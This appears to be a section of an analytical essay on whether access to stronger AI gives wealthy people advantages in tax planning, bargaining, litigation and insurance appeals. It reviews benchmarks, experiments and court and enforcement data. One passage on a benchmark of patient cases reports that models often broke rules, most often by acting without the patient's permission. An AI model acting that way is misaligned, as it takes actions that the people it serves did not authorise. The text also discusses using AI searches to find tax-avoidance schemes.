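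Public rankings also show the companies close together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic led with 1,503 points and OpenAI was fourth with 1,481. On that scale, a 22-point lead means voters would choose the leader's answer about 53% of the time. But most voters can't tell whether a partnership agreement will survive an audit, so the companies may differ more on specialist work than the ranking shows.

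People who use free models on their own computers are further behind. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best models that run on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier. Stanford HAI reports that the gap between downloadable models and the best closed ones reopened in 2025 after nearly disappearing in 2024.

### What $100,000 of computing bought

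Two people with the same model can use very different amounts of it. Free accounts and monthly subscriptions usually limit use, and heavy users pay by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. Once the Glasswing partners had used up their free credits, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens it read and $125 per million it wrote. Gemini 4 Carbon costs $2 and $10 at its introductory rate, and will later cost $4 and $20, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026).

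An attack on HAWK shows what heavy spending can achieve. HAWK is a method for signing digital messages, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard, and experts had reviewed it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one researcher set a team of Mythos Preview agents to work on it. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the mathematics behind HAWK, and mostly advised the agents on things like how to keep track of ideas.

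The agents read the published research and ran experiments. One rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another worked out how to use it. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of breaking a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in usage fees.

This result is more relevant to tax advisers than most in cryptography. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the attack extended well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Tax schemes also tend to combine rules that specialists already know. For a client with $10 million to shelter, a $100,000 search would pay for itself if it found a scheme that saved one extra cent per dollar.

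However, the HAWK agents could test their attack by running it. Anthropic's second result, an improved attack on a weakened version of a widely used cipher, was harder to check. Mythos Preview found it in about a week, also for roughly $100,000, but two researchers needed nearly a month to be confident that it was right. Checking a tax scheme is closer to checking this second result. If a specialist who charges $1,000 an hour spent 300 hours on it, the client would pay $300,000, about three times what the computing cost for each of Anthropic's results.

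Anthropic also chose which results to publish, so readers can't tell how many searches found nothing. If one in five $100,000 searches succeeded, each success would cost $500,000, and fewer clients could justify paying for it.

### How the gap becomes a delay

The price of a given AI result falls quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

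At that rate, a search that costs $100,000 today would cost about $7,700 after one year and $590 after two. The dentist can eventually buy the same search as the billionaire, so the difference in money becomes a difference in time. The length of the wait depends on how much the user is willing to pay:

**wait in years = log(price today ÷ what the user would pay) ÷ log(yearly fall in price)**

Roodman and Bye found that prices drop about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a given score, and that the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. The table uses their average and the slower rate.

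| What the user would pay | Wait if the price falls 13-fold a year | Wait if it falls 4.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | None | None |
| $10,000 | 11 months | 18 months |
| $1,000 | 22 months | 36 months |
| $100 | 32 months | 54 months |

The price of tax advice may fall more slowly than even the slower rate. The tests have answer keys, but a person has to judge a new tax scheme, and that person's fee isn't falling 13-fold a year. One reader who commented on the article similarly expected the price of finished, checked work to fall much more slowly. Another pointed out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses. If those investors are partly subsidizing prices, prices could stop falling, or rise, when they want their money back.

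The best results are also getting more expensive, while matching older ones gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running the latest frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold each year. By the time a search as good as the one on HAWK costs $590, a well-resourced client may be spending $100,000 on a better one. The dentist eventually gets the quality of search the billionaire used to have, but the billionaire may always have a better one by then.

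### When a delay still pays

Suppose a scheme would save a business owner $40,000 a year, but the owner has to wait 22 months to afford the search that finds it. If the scheme stays open for ten years, the wait costs the owner about $73,000 of a possible $400,000. If officials close it after 18 months, the owner saves nothing, while someone who found it on the first day saves $60,000. Legislators often change the rules only for future transactions, so early users may keep their savings.

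The wait may be shorter if news of the scheme spreads. An adviser who discovers it might sell it to 200 clients, one of whom might tell a journalist. But whoever pays for the discovery, such as the accounting firms that Blair-Stanek and colleagues worried about, would have a reason to keep it quiet.

Some opportunities also run out. In the scheme with two trusts, only one buyer can use each foreign-owned asset that has lost value. A bank that searches its clients' records first can secure the assets with the largest losses for its own customers. People who run the same search a year later, at a thirteenth of the price, will find smaller losses or none.

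In financial markets, the first fund to use a strategy can reduce the profit left for others. Suppose a regulation makes insurers sell a bond when its credit rating falls. A fund that uses AI to predict the sale can arrange to buy the bond cheaply. Its buying pushes the price back up, which leaves less profit for the next fund. A lead of a few hours could therefore be worth as much as a lead of a year. Most tax deductions, by contrast, don't lose value when other people claim them.

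A short lead in access to better models can also matter in a dispute, where the result depends on the two sides' relative strength. But a tax case may take years, and either side can switch to a better model before it ends.

### Private records and people to check the answers

Even as prices fall, someone still has to give a model the facts about a client. Wealth management firms are now connecting AI systems directly to their clients' records. *Mercer Advisors and Compound Planning bet big on AI for family offices* (Almazora, 2026) describes two such firms. Mercer Advisors has linked its system to brokers such as Charles Schwab and Fidelity. Compound Planning's AI agents can read a client's holdings, messages and meeting transcripts, and they prepare work for a human adviser to review.

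Complete account records matter for tax-loss harvesting, because buying back the same shares too soon can cancel the deduction even if the purchase is in a different account. Someone who uploads one brokerage statement to a chatbot may get advice that overlooks a purchase in another of the household's accounts. A system with access to every account can detect the problem.

People with far less than a billion dollars can use these services. Mercer Advisors manages more than $110 billion for over 42,000 clients, or about $2.6 million each on average. A successful dentist nearing retirement might qualify, but almost certainly not a nurse. It isn't clear how much clients gain from the technology, though. Almazora also cites a survey by the consultancy F2 Strategy, which found that most wealth managers have no formal way to measure the return on their AI spending.

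An ordinary user can close part of this gap by collecting the records and typing in the facts. But this takes time and requires knowing which facts matter, and the user still has nobody to check the answer. This difference in access will probably last longer than the others because it comes from relationships and professional fees, which don't depend on the price of computing.

### Who uses AI now

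OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, and most people can use such systems free or for a modest fee. Near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Ordinary people therefore aren't shut out of AI altogether, whereas most of them are shut out of specialist tax advice.

Very wealthy people have adopted AI too. BNY Wealth, which manages money for rich families, had a polling firm survey 251 people with at least $10 million to invest. *How AI has gone mainstream with ultra-high-net-worth investors* (Almazora, 2026) reports that 96% used AI at least once a week and that 94% thought it most effective when combined with human judgement. BNY sells advice from human advisers, so it had an interest in the second result.

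The survey is a poor guide to the access gap. It included no ordinary investors for comparison, and with only 251 people, the percentages could easily be off by several points. The results also depend heavily on wording. 54% said they were using AI to inform financial decisions, but 83% said they used "AI-driven tools" to inform investment choices. Respondents may have counted the software on their broker's website as an AI-driven tool. The most common uses were investment research and portfolio analysis, not tax planning.

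The figures for tax professionals come from companies that sell them AI. Blue J, which makes tax research software, and CPA.com surveyed more than 1,000 American practitioners. O'Bannon (2026) reports in *Blue J and CPA.com Survey Finds AI Adoption Among Tax Firms* that 60% used AI for tax research at least weekly, up from 33% in 2025, and 40% used it for tax planning. People who already like AI may be more willing to answer such a survey, so the true share could be lower, but the increase is large enough that adoption has probably grown.

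Large firms seem to be ahead of small ones. In a survey of more than 600 people by Thomson Reuters, another seller of tax software, 63% of firms with at least 30 professionals placed themselves in the two most advanced stages of adopting technology, compared with 35% of firms with one to three. *Tax industry trends 2026* (2026) lists lack of time or resources and the cost of new systems as the main obstacles. The firms rated themselves, and the results could help Thomson Reuters sell software to those that feel left behind. If the difference is real, it matters for the dentist, who is more likely than a billionaire to use a small firm.

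None of these surveys used the same questions for people with different incomes, so they can't measure the gap in use. Even a survey that did would miss how well people use AI if it only counted users. In Anthropic's work on the cipher, for example, the model stopped in its first attempts after replying that nobody could improve on the known attacks. A researcher told it, in a few badly spelled messages, to stop looking for easy results and keep trying, and it found the new attack some days later. Someone with the same model who accepted the first answer would have missed that attack.

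A price list can also mislead because customers who pay the same rate may not be able to do the same work. Fable 5 came with filters and with rules on how long Anthropic keeps customers' data. A law firm may be unwilling to upload a client's confidential papers on those terms, whereas someone with a simple tax return may not mind. A large customer can sometimes negotiate different terms that don't appear on the price list.

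## Comparing results for people with stronger AI, weaker AI and none

A better AI system is an advantage only if it changes what its user ends up with. To test this for tax, a researcher could recruit 3,000 people who had received the same kind of IRS notice over similar amounts, and randomly give them a strong system, a weak one or none. Random assignment would make the three groups similar on average, whereas people who choose to use AI may be more persistent or have better cases. After any appeals, the researcher would compare how much tax each group had saved.

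Suppose people without AI saved an average of $300. If those with the weak system saved $900 and those with the strong one saved $1,000, cheap AI would give ordinary users most of the benefit. If the figures were $400 and $1,500, it would give them very little of the benefit. The trial should also vary which AI the other side has, because a system that helps people against an official without AI might not help them against an official with the same system.

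Nobody seems to have run a trial comparing tax results for people with stronger AI, weaker AI and no AI. Researchers have run experiments on bargaining, and there are records of what happened when people used AI in court or against insurers.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) randomly assigned people a strong or a weak AI system to trade real goods for them. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each of them $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each person's AI agent then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system, and nobody could intervene.

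AI agents traded the same goods for the same people in four separate markets at once. In two of them, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Participants didn't know that the models differed or which market's deals they would carry out. The market that counted was one of the two all-Opus markets, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants then brought in their goods and exchanged them.

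The table shows the effect of having Opus rather than Haiku. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect. Researchers usually treat anything below 5% as significant.

| Result | With Opus instead of Haiku | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more | 0.1% |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 3.0% |
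| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
| Chance of selling an item | 7 percentage points higher | 5.7% |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | 37.8% |

The median item sold for $12, so a couple of dollars was noticeable. But a few expensive items raised the average price to about $20, and an average gain of $2.68 is only 13% of that. The difference was sometimes much larger. For example, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

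People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice that they were getting worse deals. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Someone who sells a bike for $38 can't know that another agent would have got $65. If the same is true outside the experiment, ordinary users who are losing money may not switch to a better system.

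The experiment had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether Haiku users did better or worse than they would have by haggling themselves. The participants were volunteers from a single AI company, spending small amounts of their employer's money. The price estimates cover only completed sales and may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers. Most importantly, selling a bike doesn't involve interpreting a law or defending the sale to an auditor, so we can't use the price differences to estimate how much tax a stronger model would save anyone.

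The gains from better prices would also disappear if everyone upgraded, because the buyer lost whatever an Opus seller gained on the price. The gains from extra deals could remain, because both sides of a sale can be better off.

### Other negotiations between unequal agents

Several experiments have used simulated goods. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), models bargained over consumer products, and larger versions of Alibaba's Qwen model got better deals than smaller ones, whether buying or selling. The seller's choice of model affected the price more than the buyer's.

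However, a stronger model doesn't always win. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over quantity and payment, and only the buyer knew how well the product would sell. Among models from the same company, the stronger one took more of the joint profit. When the weaker GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer, with the same seller, the buyer's share fell from 37.9% to 35.2%.

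This pattern did not hold across models from different companies. Google's best model took 67% of the profit as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Alibaba's best model, though highly capable, kept only 27% as a seller. A firm that bought the model with the highest general test scores could have ended up with a poor negotiator.

In Liang and Xu's study, instructions mattered more than the choice of model. Each agent was given a number for how costly delay was, and these numbers accounted for 90% of the differences in profit shares that the study's settings produced. In Project Deal, by contrast, asking an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. The results don't necessarily conflict, because an agent can use a precise figure for the cost of delay to decide when to settle, and a request to be aggressive doesn't give it that information. If choosing the right figure raises profits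 a lot, a company that can pay someone to test its agent's instructions has an advantage even over a rival with the same model.

The weakest models also made the more basic mistake of accepting contracts that lost money for one side. They did this in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the strongest. A simple program that calculates the profit before the agent signs could prevent this. Anyone could afford such a program, so the errors that lose the most money with cheap agents may also be the easiest to fix.

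Oddly, in simulated house sales in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), the very small GPT-4.1-nano often captured all the money the two sides were bargaining over, while GPT-4o-mini did poorly even when the situation favoured it. Better information doesn't guarantee a better deal either. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) told some agents what the other side cared about most. When only the seller knew, the buyer gained, because the seller made concessions without asking for anything in return.

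*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes the early evidence as showing "predictable losses for the ill-equipped agent". That description fits Project Deal and the Qwen experiment but is too strong as a general rule. The paper also mentions two proposed remedies: giving everyone a basic agent, and letting people restrict their agents to dealing with agents of similar ability.

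### Trading races and AI trading

In a negotiation, the side with the weaker agent usually still gets something, but in some financial markets a trader who is slightly slower gets nothing. For example, when news changes the value of a share, the first trader to reach an offer at the old price can take it before anyone else does.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured how the gains from these races are divided. They used messages sent to the London Stock Exchange, which include failed attempts, so they could see who lost. Ordinary market data show only the orders that succeeded. For each of the largest British companies, there was about one race a minute, and the most common length was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of all wins and losses.

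The average race was worth only about half the smallest possible price change. But races made up about a fifth of trading volume, and Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill estimated that they were worth around $5 billion a year in total across the world's stock markets. Other investors pay for this by getting slightly worse prices. A tiny lead can therefore earn a lot of money if it wins many small races outright.

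The data are from 2015, and the firms competed using fast connections and simple programs. A language model takes far longer than a few millionths of a second to answer, so a better one wouldn't directly help a firm win these races. It might help in slower ones, such as working out first what a 200-page regulation means for a bank's shares.

*Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on AI in slower trading. Hedge funds that adopted generative AI went on to earn 2–4 percentage points a year more than similar funds that didn't, after adjusting for risk. Part of the advantage came from having staff who knew how to use AI. This suggests that the gains go to firms that are already well equipped. But the funds chose whether to adopt AI, and better-run funds may have adopted it first.

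Such gains may not last. *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023) tested how well models predict share prices from news headlines. Larger models generally predicted better, but the returns from trading on the predictions fell as more investors adopted the technology. Neither study shows whether AI has increased the largest firms' share of all trading profits, and nobody seems to have measured that. The studies of Italian and American households suggest that earlier financial technology often favoured sophisticated or wealthy investors, but they don't isolate the effect of today's AI.

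### People who go to court without a lawyer

Lawsuits provide far more data on ordinary people. For two decades, about 11% of American federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, involved someone without a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that the share had risen to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. They also ran 1,600 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, through a program that detects AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. The share written with AI may be higher in state courts, which handle most American lawsuits. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of the year's civil suits, excluding debt collection, in two California counties.

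AI may not be the only reason for the increase. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* notes that filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, as household debts grew, and that federal agencies stopped bringing many cases on behalf of the public in 2025, the year of the largest jump. It also questions the detection software, because such software can make more mistakes on unfamiliar types of text.

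Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, tried to separate AI from other causes by comparing these cases with petitions in the same court districts from prisoners, who presumably have much less access to chatbots. Between 2022 and 2025, self-representation outside prison rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' cases, or 5.7 after allowing for earlier trends. The increase was largest in cases where the plaintiff has to write a long complaint. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 26% to 38% in civil rights cases but barely changed in patent, copyright and trademark cases.

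This comparison rules out causes that affect everyone in a district, such as a change in how the court records its cases. It doesn't rule out household debt or weaker federal enforcement, which affect people outside prison more. But in the districts that Zhang and colleagues studied, the share never exceeded 12.1% between 2005 and 2022, which included a severe recession, so economic hardship alone probably doesn't explain a share of 16.8%.

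AI has probably brought more people into court, but it isn't clear that it helps them once they are there. Shah and Levy compared self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, before and after capable AI arrived. The share that judges dismissed rose from 60% to 63%, and the share that settled rose from about 20% to 23%. Clear losses fell from 19% to 13%, and clear wins stayed below 1%. Because there were many more cases, the number of settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter to over 900. That could be a gain for several hundred people each quarter, although the records don't show how much money they received.

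Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, sorted individual complaints by signs of AI writing, such as sentences of similar length and words that chatbots overuse. Those that looked AI-written cited more law, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. Where one side won a judgment, the plaintiff won 3 of 47 cases with an AI-style complaint and 28 of 333 without. Those numbers are too small to show a difference in either direction.

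AI may not have caused the extra dismissals. A lawyer will often turn down a weak case, but a chatbot will usually help write it, so people who rely on AI may have weaker cases to begin with. The signs of AI writing are also unreliable for any single document, which makes it harder to detect any benefit.

The new litigants aren't mainly the poorest. Federal courts waive the $405 filing fee for people who can't pay it, and the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Many of the newcomers could apparently afford the fee but perhaps not a lawyer. The model of falling fixed costs predicts the same pattern for tax advice.

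The other side often has AI too. By mid-2025, people without lawyers were generating 38% more court records in the first 180 days of a case than before capable AI was available. For people with lawyers the increase was 23%, which Shah and Levy think lawyers' use of AI could explain. Georgetown Law says companies are using AI to file debt-collection cases in bulk. These companies count on most defendants never responding, so cheaper filing could help them more than a chatbot helps the people they sue.

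*Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) studied Reddit posts about using AI for legal problems. Where people described a clear result, favourable accounts outnumbered unfavourable ones by about 20 to 1. People who lose may be less likely to post, so this ratio is weak evidence of real success rates. Favourable results were less common when the other side had more legal representation.

In one of the best-known successes with AI, Amr Abouelmagd used ChatGPT to help write his motions in a child-custody dispute and won an order from a Supreme Court justice, according to Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026). Neither he nor his ex-wife had a lawyer. AI can also give a litigant some leverage against a law firm by raising the firm's costs. Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* quotes one person whose side got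 replies to its filings within an hour. The article also notes that no database tracks how often people win with AI.

We know more about the mistakes people make with AI, though not how common they are. Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* cites a count of 712 court decisions worldwide on AI-invented material, about 90% of them from 2025. Lawyers have made these mistakes too, but they can look up a citation in a legal database. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) notes that people without lawyers can't use the commercial databases and often don't know that AI invents cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) adds that they also write the kinds of prompts most likely to produce errors. Two people using the same model can therefore get very different results.

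Randomised trials are only beginning. Stanford University (2026) describes one that is testing clearer eviction notices, text-message reminders and free online access to court documents, and whose team is also piloting AI tools. An earlier trial in Arizona, which didn't test a chatbot, suggests that online help for tenants can't be assumed to work. It gave tenants a link to a website that explained possible defences and filled in court forms. National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* reports that the link improved neither attendance nor results overall, and made some tenants worse off.

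AI might help more if the court used it, because even defendants without a computer could benefit. In debt cases, many defendants lose by default because they never reply. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, checked 188 such default judgments in Los Angeles and found that the court should have refused 4% of them and reduced the amount in another 10%. In an experiment with 66 law students, AI cut reviewers' errors by up to 62% on the checks that took the most searching.

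Wealthy clients are still paying for the best lawyers. Zhang and colleagues report that revenue at the 100 largest American law firms grew 13% in 2025, while hours billed hardly changed at the 50 firms with data. The higher fees suggest that clients don't yet see cheap AI as a substitute, but don't prove that these lawyers get better results. The paper also cites an October 2026 test in which the leading model fully completed only about a quarter of long legal tasks. The three researchers work for a company that produces tests of legal AI, though their court and revenue figures come from other sources.

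### Appeals against refused insurance claims

A health insurance appeal is more like claiming a tax credit than fighting a lawsuit, because the patient is often asking for something the policy already covers. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* found that insurers on the government-run marketplaces refused 19% of in-network claims, or about 85 million of 451 million. Few patients appeal. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance for older Americans, appeals overturn more than 80% of contested refusals, according to Healthcare Dive.

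Claimable uses AI to write appeals against health insurance denials for about $50 each. Its co-founder told TIME (2026) that 80% of these appeals succeed and that fewer than 1% of patients who are denied coverage appeal at all. WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials* gives his figure for successful appeals as 75%. Nobody outside the company seems to have checked either success rate, and neither is better than the usual rate in Medicare Advantage. Claimable's users and Medicare Advantage patients have different illnesses and insurers, so the comparison doesn't show that the AI adds nothing, but it does mean that a high success rate isn't evidence that AI improves a patient's chances.

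The larger benefit may come from getting more people to appeal. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 people, of whom 10 appeal and 8 win. If a cheap service persuades 100 people to appeal and half of them win, 50 people get their treatment. The success rate falls from 80% to 50%, but about six times as many people benefit. Most of them wouldn't otherwise have appealed, so this is the kind of catching up that optimists expect.

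Cost is already a small obstacle to appealing an insurance denial with AI. PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* reports that a nonprofit, Counterforce Health, writes appeals for free, and that Claimable has signed deals with four drugmakers to appeal on behalf of patients. A drugmaker earns money when an insurer agrees to pay for its product, so these deals may direct the most effort towards expensive drugs.

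The choice of model hardly matters for writing a letter that asks an insurer to approve a treatment. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) tested three models on this task, and all three scored above 97% for content. Handling a whole case is much harder. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) simulates 47 real patients' cases. In one, a patient covered by two public programmes needs a new walker, and the AI agent has to find out which programme pays, get a prescription and order the walker. The table shows results for four of the 14 models tested.

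| Model | Got everything the patient needed | Also followed the required procedure | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6% | 52.5% | $5.46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.4% | 48.9% | $1.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.0% | 36.9% | $0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 6.4% | $1.12 |

This is one of the clearest gaps between strong and weak models outside bargaining. But the strongest model here cost less than $6 a case, so a patient doesn't have to be rich to use it. The patient does have to know to choose it, and price isn't a reliable guide, since Haiku cost more than Luna and did far worse. In many of the successful cases, the model also broke a rule, most often by acting without the patient's permission.

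Weaker models did much better when they were given the steps to take. In a simulation by Vasudevan and colleagues, giving two mid-range models a route known to work raised their rates of success with the correct procedure from 29.8% to 91.5% and from 44.0% to 97.2%. If a patients' group published good routes for common problems, cheap AI might perform almost as well as the best models. However, the simulation had no human advocates for comparison, and the team works for a patient-advocacy company.

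The simulated insurers didn't use their own AI to counter the agent. Real insurers increasingly use algorithms and AI to review claims in bulk, and Healthcare Dive reports that doctors and hospitals say refusals are rising. If AI lets insurers refuse more claims cheaply, patients could win many more appeals and still receive no more care.

### Benefit applications and tax questions

Benefit applications involve similar work, such as finding the right programme, collecting documents and meeting deadlines, but there seems to be no published comparison of applicants with and without AI. The court data contain one hint that people prefer human help to a chatbot where affordable human help exists. In federal appeals over Social Security benefits, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer fell from 6.4% to 4.0%, while it rose in most other kinds of case. Zhang and colleagues note that representatives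 whose fees are capped handle most of these claims.

In the Earned Income Tax Credit experiments, messages had no detectable effect on people who might not file a tax return. A chatbot could have the same limit, since people have to open it and know what to ask. It also isn't known how often the officials who decided these applications used AI.

Tax questions are closest to our subject, but the evidence about them is among the weakest. The best model scored 64% on TaxLab, which is the nearest thing to a success rate, but the test didn't measure how well ordinary people fill in the same tax returns without AI, and they make mistakes too. Johnson's refund shows that a chatbot can help someone claim money they are owed, but one case can't show how often that happens.

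In *AI is creating a new class of tax liability*, an opinion article in a trade magazine, Farris (2026) complains that accountants now have to dismantle tax advice that AI has invented before it leads to audits. The problem is surely real, but accountants are poor judges of how common it is because they mostly see the failures. They may never hear from people who get a correct answer from a chatbot, and they also miss those who act on a wrong one without calling.

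An invented deduction may cost the user nothing or leave them worse off. Suppose a chatbot makes up a $3,000 deduction for someone taxed at 22%, so their return shows a saving of $660. If the IRS finds the mistake, they have to repay the $660 with interest, and a 20% penalty would add $132. Since the IRS audits few returns, most people in this position would probably keep the money. A survey that asked people how much AI had saved them would count all of it as a success. Wealthy clients are more likely to have someone who catches the error before the IRS does, but they may also have an adviser who replaces it with a better-founded deduction.

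The IRS also uses AI, but no study has linked that use to the results of taxpayers who did or didn't use a chatbot. No one has published a comparison of the schemes that people of similar wealth got from strong and weak AI systems, either.

### Where stronger AI pays and where cheap AI is enough

The table shows who seems to gain in each area. Only the bargaining experiments controlled which model each side had, and none of the rows compares real people using strong AI, weak AI and no AI.

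| Task | Who seems to gain | Did the other side have AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Usually the side with the stronger model, if both come from one company | Yes |
| Split-second trading | A few of the fastest firms | The data predate today's AI, but all sides used fast computers |
| Slower trading | Funds that adopt AI early and have skilled staff | Increasingly |
| Lawsuits without a lawyer | More people file and settle, but they don't clearly win more often | Probably, in many cases |
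| Insurance appeals | People who would not otherwise have appealed | Often |
| Benefit applications | Unknown | Unknown |
| Tax questions and schemes | Unknown | Unknown |

A stronger AI system has the clearest advantage where one side's gain is the other's loss, especially where the winner takes everything. Contest theory would predict this, although results between different companies' models show that general ability is an imperfect guide to who does better. People who are behind look most likely to catch up where they give up money they are entitled to because claiming it is too much trouble. A system has to be good enough to complete the claim, and whether it is better than someone else's matters less.

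Tax involves both kinds of task. A worker claiming a credit is much like a patient with a valid appeal, while a company defending a doubtful deduction has an opponent. We therefore have reason to expect results to differ across the tax system, but we can't infer from this by how much.

A trial of the first kind would be fairly easy to run. Free tax clinics could offer AI to some of their clients at random and check a year later what each group had received. Testing tax avoidance schemes this way would be much harder, because few wealthy people would accept a randomly assigned adviser, and the results might not be known until the audits and court cases were over.

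## Assessing whether tax authorities and regulators can respond

A scheme that saves tax today may save nothing once the tax authority responds. To respond, officials have to learn that the scheme exists, judge whether the law allows it, find the people who used it, and close it by changing or reinterpreting a rule. They can be quick at one step and very slow at another, so it helps to measure how long each step takes.

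### Ten years of conservation easements

A conservation easement is a binding promise not to develop land. An American who donates one to a conservation group can deduct the resulting fall in the land's value. In the syndicated version, a promoter puts land into a partnership, sells shares in it to investors, and finds an appraiser who will say that the land could have become, for example, a luxury resort. The partnership then donates the easement, and the investors share an inflated deduction.

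Suppose an investor pays $100,000 and receives a $400,000 deduction. At a tax rate of 37%, the deduction saves $148,000, so the investor makes $48,000 by giving to charity.

In December 2016 the IRS published a notice making syndicated conservation easement deals a "listed transaction", its term for a known avoidance scheme that people must report. Courts later held that a notice wasn't enough, as Federal Tax Procedure's *Treasury Promulgates Syndicated Easement Listed Transaction Regulations* (2024) explains. The IRS had to propose a regulation, invite public comments and then issue a final version. The main dates below come from Miller & Chevalier's *IRS and Treasury Issue Final Syndicated Conservation Easement Regulations* (2024) and the IRS regulation, *Syndicated Conservation Easement Transactions as Listed Transactions* (2024).

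| Date | What happened | Time since the notice |
|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2016 | IRS notice tells users and advisers to report the scheme | – |
| March 2022 | An appeals court, in a case about another scheme, rejects listing by notice | 5 years 2 months |
| November 2022 | The Tax Court rejects the easement notice | 5 years 10 months |
| 8 December 2022 | The IRS proposes a regulation | 5 years 11 months |
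| 29 December 2022 | Congress disallows most such deductions for later donations | 6 years |
| June 2024 | An appeals court also rejects the easement notice | 7 years 5 months |
| 8 October 2024 | The IRS issues the final regulation | 7 years 9 months |
| May 2026 | More than 1,100 cases remain open | 9 years 4 months |

The IRS had recognised the scheme by 2016, and it identified many users because they reported their involvement before the courts threw out the notice. Closing the scheme took six years, and the new law did not apply to earlier donations. Judging individual cases has taken longest. The National Taxpayers Union's *New IRS Settlement Offer on Conservation Easements Faces Headwinds* describes a case in which two partnerships claimed $36 million in deductions for donations made in 2016. The IRS refused the deductions in 2020. The Tax Court allowed just under $3 million, and an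 appeals court upheld that decision in March 2026.

Other shelters have taken even longer. In November, the Tenth Circuit ruled against a couple who were still contesting the IRS's refusal to allow a $78.5 million loss, in a case that went back to their 1999 tax return (*Blum v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, 2026).

Losing in court years later can still be expensive for the investor. The IRS (2026) reports that the Tax Court has, on average, allowed 6% of the deduction claimed for an easement and has generally imposed a 40% penalty. At those rates, our investor would owe about $139,000 in tax and $56,000 in penalties. Including the original $100,000, the investor would end up about $147,000 worse off than someone who never took part, not counting years of interest. But the promoter may keep the fee, so slow enforcement deters sellers less than it should.

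The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, blames the IRS for the backlog. It says the agency claimed the easement was worth nothing in 97% of the pending partnership cases and took every one to court, where 19 judges handle them alongside other taxpayers' disputes. The IRS has made several settlement offers, but the rounds before 2026 resolved only 405 cases. In August, three months after its latest offer, the IRS (2026) set up a special office for these cases. It conceded that standard letters with fixed deadlines did not suit the full range of them, a problem that software for sending letters faster would not have solved.

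### How quickly AI could produce variants

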